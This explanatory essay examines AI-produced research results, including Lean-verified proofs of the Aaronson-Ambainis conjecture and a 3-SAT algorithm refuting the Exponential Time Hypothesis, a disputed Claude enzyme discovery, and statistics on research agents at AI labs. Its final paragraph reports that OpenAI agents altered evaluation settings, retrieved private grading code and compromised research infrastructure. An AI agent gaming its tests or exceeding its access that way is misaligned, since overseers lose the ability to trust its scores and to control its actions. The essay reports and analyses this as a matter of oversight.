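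The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran its own research system on an unreleased Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean accepted it. The system later improved the result twice. InternetUA's *ШІ за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) reports that Jim Halverson, one of the project's leaders, also checked the proof and that the physicist Phiala Shanahan examined its Lean version. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August then studied the full argument and wrote a shorter explanation of it.

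Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says he hasn't yet understood the proof. He believes it because Lean accepted it and experts have gone through it and understood it. This is appropriate reliance, even though the conjecture is his own. The alternative, waiting for people to read a proof and agree, has already failed for this problem. Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof in 2019, but Aaronson later added to *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that they had retracted it after another mathematician found an apparently fatal flaw in one of its lemmas, the smaller results a proof depends on. Lean would have rejected a flawed proof of that lemma.

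Anthropic's result concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of *n* on-off switches meets every condition in a list, where each condition involves three switches. There are 2ⁿ possible settings. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed must grow exponentially with *n*, whatever the method. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, producing 14 million tokens with "no human input". Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The paper's listing describes the text as mainly AI-generated and gives the level of human understanding as "some parts".

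| | Cohen–Lenstra case | Aaronson–Ambainis | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posed the problem | Cohen and Lenstra | Aaronson and Ambainis | Impagliazzo and Paturi |
| Found the argument | DeepMind's agents, guided by Pagano | PSI's system, running an Anthropic model | Anthropic's model, with no human input |
| Checked each step | Lean | Lean | Lean |
| Examined the Lean version | Nobody outside DeepMind by December 5 | Shanahan | AI models, then outside volunteers |

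In all three cases, the AI had effective control over the argument, but people had posed the problem long before, so it didn't have to work out which question was worth asking. "No human input" is the strongest claim of the three, but it covers only the search for the core algorithm. It's also hard to say how much of PSI's success came from the model, because Aaronson doesn't know what role PSI's own software played.

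### What people still had to judge

Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) looks at how well the Lean files for 3-SAT match the papers. Its headline is misleading because Lean checked the steps of the proof, while copies of the AI compared the Lean version with the printed one, which Lean can't do. A model that misreads a definition when writing the Lean file may misread it again when reviewing the file. Anthropic kept the file with the formal statement short so that people could read it. One volunteer, Totó Busnello, has read it but did not compare it with the paper.

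OpenAI's model had found a similar algorithm on the same day. Its Lean proof establishes a slightly slower running time than the one stated in the paper, which shows how a formal statement can differ from the announced one. The slower time is still fast enough to refute the hypothesis, so the difference matters only to someone who wants to use the exact figure.

Both companies' Lean proofs also measured time on a theoretical machine, while the papers describe an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, an outside researcher, reported in November that he had closed this gap with checks that Claude agents wrote. He notes that someone still has to read Lean's definition of the hypothesis to judge whether it matches the textbook one. These issues give little reason to doubt the refutation, because two companies' models reached it separately and, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation*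 (2026), researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

DeepMind's theorem is harder to examine in this way for now. *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had not published the Lean code by December 5. Outside mathematicians could read the 261 pages of the two papers, but not the much shorter formal statements, which a human reader most needs to check. Once the code is public, anyone will be able to run Lean on it.

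People also have to judge whether a theorem matters. The new 3-SAT algorithm takes about 2 to the power of *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*) steps, ignoring a constant in the exponent. If that constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent for a million switches would be about 967,000 instead of a million. Either way, there are far too many steps to run, so the algorithm has no obvious practical use. Its importance is theoretical, because more than 800 papers, by Anthropic's count, assume the hypothesis or a stronger one, and researchers now have to work out which of those papers' conclusions still hold.

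People can also draw a wrong conclusion from a correct theorem. After PSI's announcement, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told his 137,000 followers on X that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one type of quantum advantage, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist. The theorem doesn't affect Shor's algorithm for factoring large numbers, which depends on a repeating pattern that random inputs almost never have. A reader would be right to accept the Lean proof, but giving up on quantum computing because of it would mean relying on someone's mistaken summary.

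### An enzyme discovery and a dispute

Biologists have no equivalent of Lean. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes. Other researchers can look for the same sequences in a database, but only laboratory experiments can show what the enzymes do. Their function was still unknown in early October, so the discovery's usefulness was unclear.

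The discovery's novelty is also in dispute. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calling it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that Claude was not trained on users' transcripts and that the company's biology team can't access them.

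Two groups can also reach the same finding independently, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did with 3-SAT on the same day. The overlap with the Copenhagen work therefore doesn't by itself show that information passed between them. But a single human suggestion about which sequences to look at could have redirected the whole search, which used about 20,000 agent-hours. Counting hours or messages would hide that contribution, just as counting messages in the X-ray experiment was a poor measure of who had supplied the ideas. The agents' original instructions, and any changes people made during the search, would be better evidence.

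Even if biology had a proof checker like Lean, it wouldn't have settled these questions, because Lean doesn't test whether a theorem is new or record who thought of it. Those questions are easier to answer for a famous conjecture, because specialists usually know whether anyone has solved it. But nobody outside Copenhagen could have known about an unpublished enzyme system unless the team had told them.

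### How AI companies divide the work

AI companies also use agents for their own research, mostly to write code and run experiments. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it now had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

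OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October, agents working without help completed 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for inference (running a finished model).

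The average therefore depends on which tasks researchers delegate. If these were the only two kinds of task, and 40% of tasks were monitoring, agents would succeed 47% of the time. If researchers raised the monitoring share to two-thirds, the rate would rise to 61% without any improvement in the agents. Some of the rise since March could have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, which is also valuable but wouldn't show that the agents could do more.

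Longer tasks needed more human help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports, based on OpenAI's September figures, that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. This figure covers only successful tasks, including those completed with human help, so it can't be compared with the 46% to show how fast performance falls as tasks get longer.

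*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026) reports Google DeepMind's figures from October. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Both can be true because an agent can write every line of a change after a person has told it to try another approach.

OpenAI's agents successfully finished 46% of tasks without help, counting only tasks of a certain length that researchers had chosen to delegate. At DeepMind, 12% of code changes involved no person. Because these percentages measure different things, they don't show that OpenAI's agents work alone more often than DeepMind's.

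Suppose an agent receives ten tasks. It monitors five training runs alone, which changes no code, and needs a person's help with five programming tasks, which produce 20 code changes. The share of work it did unaided is half if we count tasks, but none if we count code changes.

Neither figure measures how well people supervise the work. A person may steer a code change and still miss a bug in it, or may let an agent finish without help and then read its result carefully. To measure overreliance, the companies would have to look for errors in work that people accepted and check whether anyone should have expected them. Fortune (2026) reports that several OpenAI teams have stopped holding office hours for researchers who need help with problems, because agents now do much of that work. This saves time but may give colleagues fewer chances to notice mistakes.

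Research agents can also interfere with the tests people use to judge them. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents ran commands on the company's research computers on July 19, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. A supervisor who saw only a good score after such changes would have had little reason to question it. Help Net Security reports that on July 20 OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Some training later resumed under tighter security.
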